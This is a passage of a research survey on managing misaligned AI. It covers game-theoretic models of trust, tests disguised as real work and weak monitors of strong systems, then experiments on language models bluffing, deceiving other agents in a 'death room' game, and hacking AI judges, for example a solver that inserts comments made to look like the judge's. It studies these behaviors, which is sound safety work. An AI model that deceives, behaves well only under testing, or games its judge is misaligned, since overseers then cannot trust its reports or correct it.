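*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits the harm a misaligned AI can do by restricting what it learns about each case. In the paper's example, a risky treatment would succeed for 40% of patients and fail for 60%. The designer earns 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure, so without more information she treats nobody and earns 0. She gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into two groups, containing 40% and 60% of them, and asks how the attribute relates to whether treatment would succeed. She can check only that the answer is consistent with treatment succeeding for 40% of all patients.

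In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so she earns 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report passes her check. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If she gives the best case a weight of p and the worst case 1 − p, she should use the AI only if p is at least 60%.

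A rarer attribute is safer. Suppose it picks out slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI can never persuade her to treat the remaining patients, because fewer than half of them would need treatment even if they included every patient who does. She gains or loses at most 0.2, so the AI is worth using if p is above 50%. If p is above two thirds, she does better with the original attribute, which lets an aligned AI help more patients. Fudenberg and Liang find that, in general, the designer should let the AI identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leave the remaining patients undivided.

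In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the designer fix the share of patients who receive treatment. With a quota of 40%, the AI could fill every place with a patient who doesn't need treatment, so she loses at most 0.4 instead of 0.6. She can reduce the risk further by choosing information that can prove a patient will benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 20%. With this information and a quota of 25%, she gains 0.25 in the best case and loses 0.15 in the worst, because one in five of the patients the AI chooses still benefits. Using the AI is then worthwhile if p is above 37.5%.

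The revised paper finds that this kind of asymmetry is best where treatment is unlikely to help, and the reverse asymmetry where it is likely to help. A cautious designer relies on the AI only in groups where the chance of success is close to 50%. But she must know how much the AI could learn from each piece of information. A model with broad medical knowledge may be able to infer a patient's condition from details that seem harmless to her.

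### Believing a report up to a point

In *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), the judge makes the decision herself but limits how much any report can influence her. With a known probability, her adviser is aligned and reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it can send any message, and she prepares for the one that would hurt her most. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she should take reports at face value within a "trust region" and treat any report outside it as if it were at the region's edge.

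Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. After seeing its evidence, the adviser's probability of "yes" could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance from the truth, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Her trust region runs from 1 − t to t. Reports above t come from aligned advisers who are confident of "yes" and from misaligned ones who think "no" is more likely. Setting t equal to the share of these reports for which the answer really is yes gives

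4α(1 − t)² = (1 − α)(4t − 1)

| Chance that the adviser is aligned (α) | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None that would change her mind |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser is 80% likely to be aligned, she should act on a report of 95% as if it were 67%. She should be most suspicious of extreme reports because a misaligned adviser does the most damage with them.

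When she has only two actions and no information of her own, she should generally either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. In the earlier code example, she is right two thirds of the time if she rejects everything. If she follows an adviser that knows whether the code is safe, she is right with probability α, so she should follow it only if α is above 2/3. A less reliable adviser can be worth following when a question has many possible answers. If ten answers are equally likely, she is right 10% of the time on her own, so even an adviser that is 11% likely to be aligned can help her.

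As in Hart and colleagues' evidence games, she doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because it is also her best response to the most harmful strategy a misaligned adviser could use. But she must know α, and the rule is too cautious if misaligned systems are biased but not trying to hurt her.

### Tests that look like real work

An overseer could instead try to identify misaligned systems before giving them any authority. But a misaligned system can behave well during tests and misbehave afterward. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an overseer who can make tests look the same as real tasks and erase the system's memory between them, so the system has to behave well with the same probability γ every time.

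Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 if the overseer deploys it and it misbehaves, loses 1 if it behaves well after deployment, and gets 0 if she never deploys it. She deploys only systems that pass all of N tests. The misaligned system's average payoff is

γᴺ(1 − 2γ)

which is highest at γ = N/(2(N + 1)). With one test, it behaves well a quarter of the time, so she deploys it 25% of the time. With three tests she deploys it about 5% of the time, and with ten tests about 0.04%. An aligned system passes every time.

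If a misaligned system gains enough from deployment, she may do better to deploy it and keep it mostly well-behaved than to screen it out. Suppose it gains 3 from misbehaving after deployment, while she gains 2 from good behavior and loses 1 from bad. The system would accept deployment even if it had to behave well almost 75% of the time. She could run many tests and deploy any system that behaves well in at least 74% of them. A misaligned system would then do best by behaving well just slightly more often than that. She would have to commit to this rule in advance, because the test results would often reveal that the system was misaligned. Screening out misaligned systems doesn't require commitment.

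Chen and colleagues show that running many tests still screens out misaligned systems when those systems get imperfect hints about whether a task is real. A misaligned system that could recognize real tasks with certainty would pass every test. The method therefore depends on how realistic the tests are, and Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that realism affects whether a model believes it is in a test.

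### A weak monitor for a strong system

Some developers use a weaker AI model that they trust to monitor a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues model a monitor that can see the strong system's bias b, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but doesn't know the state. They compare three powers that a human could give the monitor:

- *Permissions:* it either lets the strong system act freely or imposes a default action of 1/2.
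- *Delegation:* it chooses which actions to permit.
- *Rewards:* it chooses a reward for each action.

If the monitor is unbiased and b is 0.12, the human loses 0.0144 with permissions and 0.0121 with delegation, as in the budget example. With rewards she loses nothing, because the monitor charges the strong system 0.24 for each unit it spends, which exactly offsets its bias toward overspending. Rewards for people are more expensive. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, find that a principal who pays for advice should never pay the agent to reveal everything he knows, even though she could.

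A biased monitor may misuse these powers. Suppose it wants to spend 0.1 too much, and the strong system has either no bias or a bias of 0.3. The human's average loss then depends on how likely the strong system is to be biased:

| Chance that the strong system is biased | Permissions | Delegation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

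When the monitor controls rewards, it always makes the strong system overspend by 0.1, even if the strong system would have spent the right amount. The human benefits from giving the monitor this control only if the strong system is likely enough to have a larger bias of its own. Otherwise, the human does better to give the monitor less power.

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward schedules that leads to the right action whatever the monitor's bias, as long as the human knows an upper limit on that bias. The monitor reports the strong system's bias, and the report determines the schedule. The monitor tells the truth because, if it lied, the schedule would sometimes make the strong system prefer an extreme action that is much worse for the monitor.

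An honest mistake by the monitor triggers the same extreme actions. Suppose the monitor's bias is at most 0.1 and the extreme action is to spend 1.6 times the budget. If the monitor underestimates the strong system's bias by 0.05, the strong system takes this action 5% of the time, and the human loses 0.022 on average. If she had instead given complete freedom to a system with a bias of 0.12, she would have lost only 0.0144.

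### One decision or every decision

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment than delegating every decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that a person should be willing to let an AI system make any decision she might face only if she expects to agree with its preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and goals. This result assumes that the range of possible decisions is rich enough.

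The budget system fails this test even with a bias of 0.12. If a project needs 0.55 and the only options are to spend 0.50 or 0.70, the system chooses 0.70. Such cases don't matter much when the manager delegates ordinary budgets, because the system's knowledge is worth more to her on average. But if she delegates everything, she also delegates decisions where she already knows the right answer and the system would choose differently.

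An AI system may also face different decisions than a person would, because it can do more. Herrmann and colleagues call this its *reach*. Greater reach can justify delegating to a capable but somewhat misaligned system if it opens better opportunities. It can also make delegation worse, for example if the system has learned ways to manipulate people that its user would never have considered.

Debate formally leaves the decision with the judge. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A judge who can't follow a debate and picks the more confident side has the right to decide but lacks effective control.

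The judge does better to keep the decision than to delegate it if the debate informs her well enough. With a bias of 0.12, debate would have to bring her average squared error below 0.0121 to beat capped delegation, which means a typical error below about 0.11, or 11% of the budget. She would need to know the bias to set the best cap, but not to benefit from debate.

Delegation also doesn't help when the speaker wants the same action in every state. The code reviewer in the earlier example would deploy everything and be right one time in three, and a debater that only wants to win has no reason to choose a good action.

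Authority also affects how hard a system works to find the truth. Ball and Gao study an agent that must expend effort to learn the state. An agent with little control over the decision has little reason to investigate. If the agent's bias is small, the principal does best to forbid actions close to the one the agent would choose without investigating, which makes staying uninformed worse for the agent. Debate can motivate investigation while the principal keeps control, as with Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates.

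In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the debates take place only during training. So a user who later acts on the system's answer without checking it has in effect delegated the decision, and her loss depends on any bias that remains after training.

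## How language models behave in economists' communication games

The economic models assume that speakers pursue their own payoffs and foresee how the judge will respond, but a language model may do neither. Several research groups have tested this by describing a game in a prompt and recording how language models play it without being trained for the task.

### State plus bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. As in the budget example, the judge wants an action equal to the state ω, and the speaker wants ω + b. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the exact state, its bias and its goal, and requested one short message. They tested five levels of bias and made 39,569 calls in total.

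Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed about the state by splitting the state's range, from 0 to 1, into 20 equal bins. A score of 1 means that the messages always identify the state's bin, and 0 means that they give no information about it.

| Bias b | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
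|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium. Their usual message was the state ω plus the bias b. If a project needs 0.50 and b is 0.12, a typical message is "0.62." At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of ω + b. A judge who knows the formula can subtract the bias and recover the state. As in the budget example, this behavior cannot be an equilibrium, because a speaker who expected the subtraction would exaggerate more.

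It isn't clear that these messages are lies. The prompt doesn't specify what a number in a message stands for, and 0.62 is the amount the model wants the manager to spend. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff or stressed honesty.

Being so open didn't hurt the models either. The judge was a statistical program that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to the messages afterward, so it could correct for any consistent exaggeration. With this judge, a speaker loses less by revealing everything than by naming only the equilibrium ranges.

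### Able to be vague, but not inclined to be

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Four of the eight models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With the hint, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. Without the hint, no reasoning model played the equilibrium at any positive bias. The hint raised the speaker's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

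A model could name the right ranges without working them out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in its training data. To check for this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also asked for two more ranges than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave a true equilibrium range in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 often followed the misleading instruction, using labels such as "Interval 9."

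The original analysis missed the reasoning models' ability because the program that played the judge took only the first number in each message and put all these numbers on one scale. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At the lowest bias, GPT-5.5 stated correct equilibrium ranges in 80% of its messages but received an information score of only 0.17. Once the program treated ranges, labels and single values separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then confirmed the result without a fitted program, by searching the messages for correct ranges.

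Models also differ in how well they play persuasion games, in which the speaker commits to a rule in advance. *Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models on 62 settings with known solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, followed the theory closely enough to pass.

### People also reveal more than they should

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years of laboratory experiments support the prediction that speakers convey less as their interests diverge from the judge's. But like language models, the human subjects convey more than the theory allows in equilibrium.

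In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) used states of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and gave the speaker a bias of up to 4. At a bias of 4, no equilibrium conveys any information, so the average state after any message should be 5. But when speakers said "5," the state averaged 3.25. The state was 1 in 44% of these cases, which fits a speaker who added the bias to the state, as the language models do. In another 29%, the state was 5.

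Cai and Wang sorted about three quarters of their subjects into types, including speakers who always tell the truth and speakers who name the action they want. A judge who hears "5" from this mix of speakers cannot tell which type sent it. The language models mostly followed one formula, so their messages were easier to decode. The human subjects showed no sign of approaching equilibrium over 31 rounds, although their average payoffs were close to the equilibrium prediction.

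### Listeners who doubt a true warning

Language models respond to one another's unverifiable messages. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) that small models playing repeated games switched moves between rounds 19% of the time when they exchanged one-sentence messages before each move, compared with 64% when they didn't. But those messages concerned the models' own plans, and a listener has more reason to doubt a speaker who claims to know a fact the listener doesn't.

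*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims in a game with four AI agents and four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" that only one agent can identify. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then choose rooms. In a food room, a lone agent earns 2, two agents earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1.

If all four avoid the death room, at least two have to share, so they average at most 1.5. If one of them enters it, the other three can each earn 2. The informed agent can therefore gain from someone else's mistake, even though the group's best possible total falls from 6 to 5.

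Casey and colleagues ran the game 392 times with eight models and counted an informed agent as deceptive if it lied, steered others toward the death room or kept quiet. By this broad definition, the informed agent was deceptive in 73% of runs, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew. Casey and colleagues identified only one run in which the informed agent's main behavior was making a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge. Their prompt encouraged secrecy, because they told every agent to maximize its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret.

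Honest warnings did little good. When the informed agent named the death room outright, another agent still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs. Across the 79 honest runs, about half of the 237 uninformed agents questioned the warning, and 44% of those who did entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. The group's plan does not seem to explain their doubt, since it was already sending only 15 of the 237 to the death room when the first warning came, and those 15 expressed less doubt than the others.

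The doubters had some reason for suspicion, because they didn't know that anyone was informed and an agent that wanted a food room to itself could have given the same warning. In another version of the game, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Listeners also began to believe honest warnings, and someone entered the death room in only one of 229 honest runs.

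This resembles unraveling, which requires the judge to know that the speaker has information. But the informed agent had no proof to show, so it could still lie when the others asked. The number of runs classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied knowing anything.

Wording may also affect whether listeners believe a warning. Casey and colleagues made another model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest, once by training it further and once by adjusting its internal activations while it ran. Among listeners, 37% questioned the trained version's one-line warnings, but only 4% questioned the adjusted version's longer ones.

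### Bluffing for a fee

The cheap-talk benchmark gave models no reason to hide the state. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied a speaker that can profit from hiding it. An AI agent reports how likely it is to succeed at a task, and a user decides whether to delegate. A finished task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 or pay the agent 0.10, so she should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

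Each task gives the agent either an 85% or a 15% chance of success, and the agent reports one of these numbers. The game lasts two rounds. If every agent reported honestly, the user would attribute any failure to bad luck and bluffing would carry no penalty, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to the language model gpt-oss-120b and told it the true odds of success for each task. It reported an 85% chance of success for nearly all of the easy tasks and for 56% of the hard ones. If one task in five were easy, an agent that bluffed at this rate would succeed at 36% of the tasks for which it reported 85%.

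The theory also predicts when bluffing pays. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current round's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time. If one failure would lose the user's trust, bluffing pays when

δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 0.46

The model did bluff more often above this point. But it also did so in settings where its reputation would have survived a failure, where the theory predicts that it would bluff every time. Across the settings where the theory predicts constant bluffing, the model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks.

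The model showed this restraint while still pursuing the payoff. Arghal and colleagues also asked it to estimate its earnings from each report, and when the two estimates differed, it sent the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time. But it underestimated what a high report would earn. In settings where the user always delegated after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68% on average. When the next fee was certain, it expected to earn less than half of it. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more.

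In a second test, the model had to estimate its chance of correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions, and it could report any confidence from 0 to 1.

| | Asked directly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

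A judge can correct for a constant exaggeration, but here the reports also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For the two-report game, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believes the model loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent, and that 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed.

These results come from one model, which was told in the prompt that it was "STRATEGIC" and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. Changing the prompt's wording raised the user's loss to as much as 85%.

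Bargaining experiments also suggest that models make poor use of private information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), informed agents generally made softer opening offers and conceded more, so their information didn't get them a better price, although one seller did call $1.95 a "fair price" for a bag of rice it would have sold for $1.29. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), there were two types of buyer, and buyers truthfully revealed their type in about half of their turns and posed as the other type in only 1% to 4%.

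### Evidence that a speaker can withhold

No published study appears to test language models in a disclosure game, where the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. The nearest experiment, in Cheng, Shen and colleagues' *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), tests only the judge. Models acted as a court hearing evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and the larger ones changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But a program presented the evidence in a fixed order and eventually showed all of it, so the models never had to decide what missing evidence meant.

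People often get that step wrong. Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silence too much. In the laboratory experiment of *When Public Signals Backfire*, a public signal about the speaker's information could leave judges less informed than if they had never seen it. Speakers disclosed less when the signal was more favorable, and judges' guesses after silence moved toward the signal. Researchers could run the same test on AI judges by showing them a good benchmark score and letting the speaker withhold a bad test result.

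### Honesty as a habit

A model's openness in these games seems to depend heavily on its training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. It first confirmed that each model knew what a customer was entitled to, then gave the model an incentive to deny the claim. Deception rates varied widely between model families, and further training for honesty reduced them.

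Casey and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.6-27B shows the same effect when the rules and payoffs stay fixed. The original model was deceptive in 86% of runs, the version with honesty training in 6%, and the version with adjusted activations in none. The two more honest versions did worse for themselves. The original had a food room to itself in 80% of runs, compared with 37% for the trained version and 27% for the one with adjusted activations.

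When a model reveals more than equilibrium predicts, the most likely explanation is a tendency it had before the game. The payoffs in these experiments were only numbers in a prompt, and losing points by revealing more did not change the model's weights for the next game. Training that rewarded winning would reinforce whatever messages won, so it might remove this tendency.

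## What happens when models are trained to win debates or convince verifiers

Economic theory can show that honesty is an equilibrium of the game debaters play in training, but a model could still end up dishonest after playing that game many thousands of times. Several research groups have now trained debaters or tested individual parts of the process.

### From an equilibrium to an honest model

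*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish to base a safety case on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, here an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, but they hope better techniques will change that.

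A developer who started from a proof that debate has a truthful equilibrium would need five further steps:

1. Training converges, so the debaters' strategies settle down.
2. They settle at a truthful equilibrium and not at some other one.
3. Along the way, the debaters try the honest arguments that would win.
4. The judge responds to arguments as the theory assumes.
5. The model stays honest after training ends.

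Training can fail to converge without anyone noticing. Suppose one model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the critic, attacks the answers. A solver that hides its mistakes in algebra may do well until the critic learns to check algebra. The solver then moves its mistakes to arithmetic, and back to algebra once the critic has switched to checking arithmetic. Each side could win half of the debates throughout, so the win rate wouldn't reveal the cycle.

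In cheap talk, an uninformative equilibrium exists because the judge can learn to ignore the speaker. Most debate experiments rule this out by freezing the judge's weights. Only the debaters then adapt, and because one side's gain is the other's loss, each debater's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium. The equilibria can still differ in truthfulness. If the judge accepts a common misconception as often as the true answer, the solver has no reason to prefer the truth. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the rules of a debate determine its equilibria, while the prompts and the models' initial weights influence which one training reaches.

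The third step matters because reinforcement learning can reward only the arguments a model tries. Suppose a critic would always win by pointing out a subtle error but does so in only one debate in 1,000. It tries a confident bluff in one debate in ten, and the bluff works half the time. The bluff initially earns a reward 50 times as often (0.1 × 0.5 compared with 0.001 × 1), so training strengthens it first, even though the honest critique is the better strategy.

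Careful reward design may not be enough to align incentives. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Experiments before 2025

The early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one AI speaker. In the original version, researchers assign the speaker an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time.

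In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the speakers could read and quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so the experiment resembled a disclosure game. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, judges agreed more with stronger speakers and so became less accurate, according to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025). When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The weak point was therefore the honest debater's ability to refute a false claim.

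*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An opponent seems to help most when it can supply facts the judge lacks, which is much easier than helping the judge reason about facts the judge already has.

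In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. But they assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time. Such training can make models better advocates but can't teach them to choose true answers, which was the purpose of the original debate proposal.

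Kirchner and colleagues showed that prover-verifier training can teach a model to make its work checkable, though the model loses some accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this method trains for legible reasoning more than for true conclusions.

### Judges who check a critique and judges who repeat it

Elasky and colleagues also tested how a judge responds to an opponent's objection. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then labeled the solution right or wrong. In their version of consultancy, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. Neither setup required a model to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

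They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. They also read transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in score from debate | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
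| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | None | 67% | 53% |

A critic that only says it disagrees is engaging in cheap talk. If it names an input on which the program fails, the judge can check the objection by working through that input. The first three judges used critiques this way, as pointers to something worth checking. The last two tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony, and they did less of their own checking after receiving a critique.

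In the first three pairings, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two it was about equally good, so even a judge that believed every critique would have gained little. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and describes the pattern as a minimum ability that a judge needs before debate helps.

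Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the coding problems, a second solver defending its own answer did not help as much, just as a second prosecutor adds nothing in Bayesian persuasion. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed at least 94% of the time. But rebuttals are most useful against bluffs, and these critics had not learned to bluff because they had not been trained against the judge.

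### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after people read a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the subject. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

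Among people who read a debate and judged alone, 41% picked the true statement beforehand and 58% afterward. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but these judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Majority votes did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 43% to 62.5%. A supervisor could also use only confident verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

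The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models started far above the human judges, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give AI judges false beliefs. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. It is hard to tell whether true arguments failed to persuade these judges or the judges were just following their instructions.

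Debaters trained on people's verdicts might learn to exploit people's cognitive biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, estimated how much this could matter. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or the influence of whatever the judge had read first, while keeping the evidence nearly the same.

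Across 369 people, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. If the honest side would normally win 55% of debates, a shift of that size in the liar's favor would reduce this to about 46%. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own, although all four estimated effects were in the same direction.

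Two features of the design probably increased the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one of six AI judges. This makes the experiment more like training, which also keeps whatever works on the judge. The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out fallacies as it could in a real debate.

### Training against a weaker judge

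Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judging the solutions. They compared debate with two ways of training a solver alone. One rewarded the solver for correct answers, which should give the best possible results. The other rewarded it for convincing the judge with no critic present.

Accuracy rose under every method, and debate finished between the other two. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. It even called a solution correct in its first speech and then denounced it in its last, when the solver could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues blame rules that let the critic speak last and rewarded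 it only when the judge rejected a solution.

The solver could keep improving even if the judge is usually wrong, because its incentive depends on how much a correct answer raises its chance of winning. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 42% of its verdicts are right, yet a correct solution is three times as likely to win as a wrong one. A judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but would give the solver no incentive to be correct. Wells and colleagues ran each method only once, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

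*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind with harder problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

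Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that models trained by reinforcement learning easily exploit AI math judges that have had no special preparation.

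With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| What determined the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the first and last rows. Keeping accuracy at that level matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

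Debate also needed tight rules. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

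### What a trained critic learns

By the end of training, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment rarely conceded, even when the solution was right. It often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

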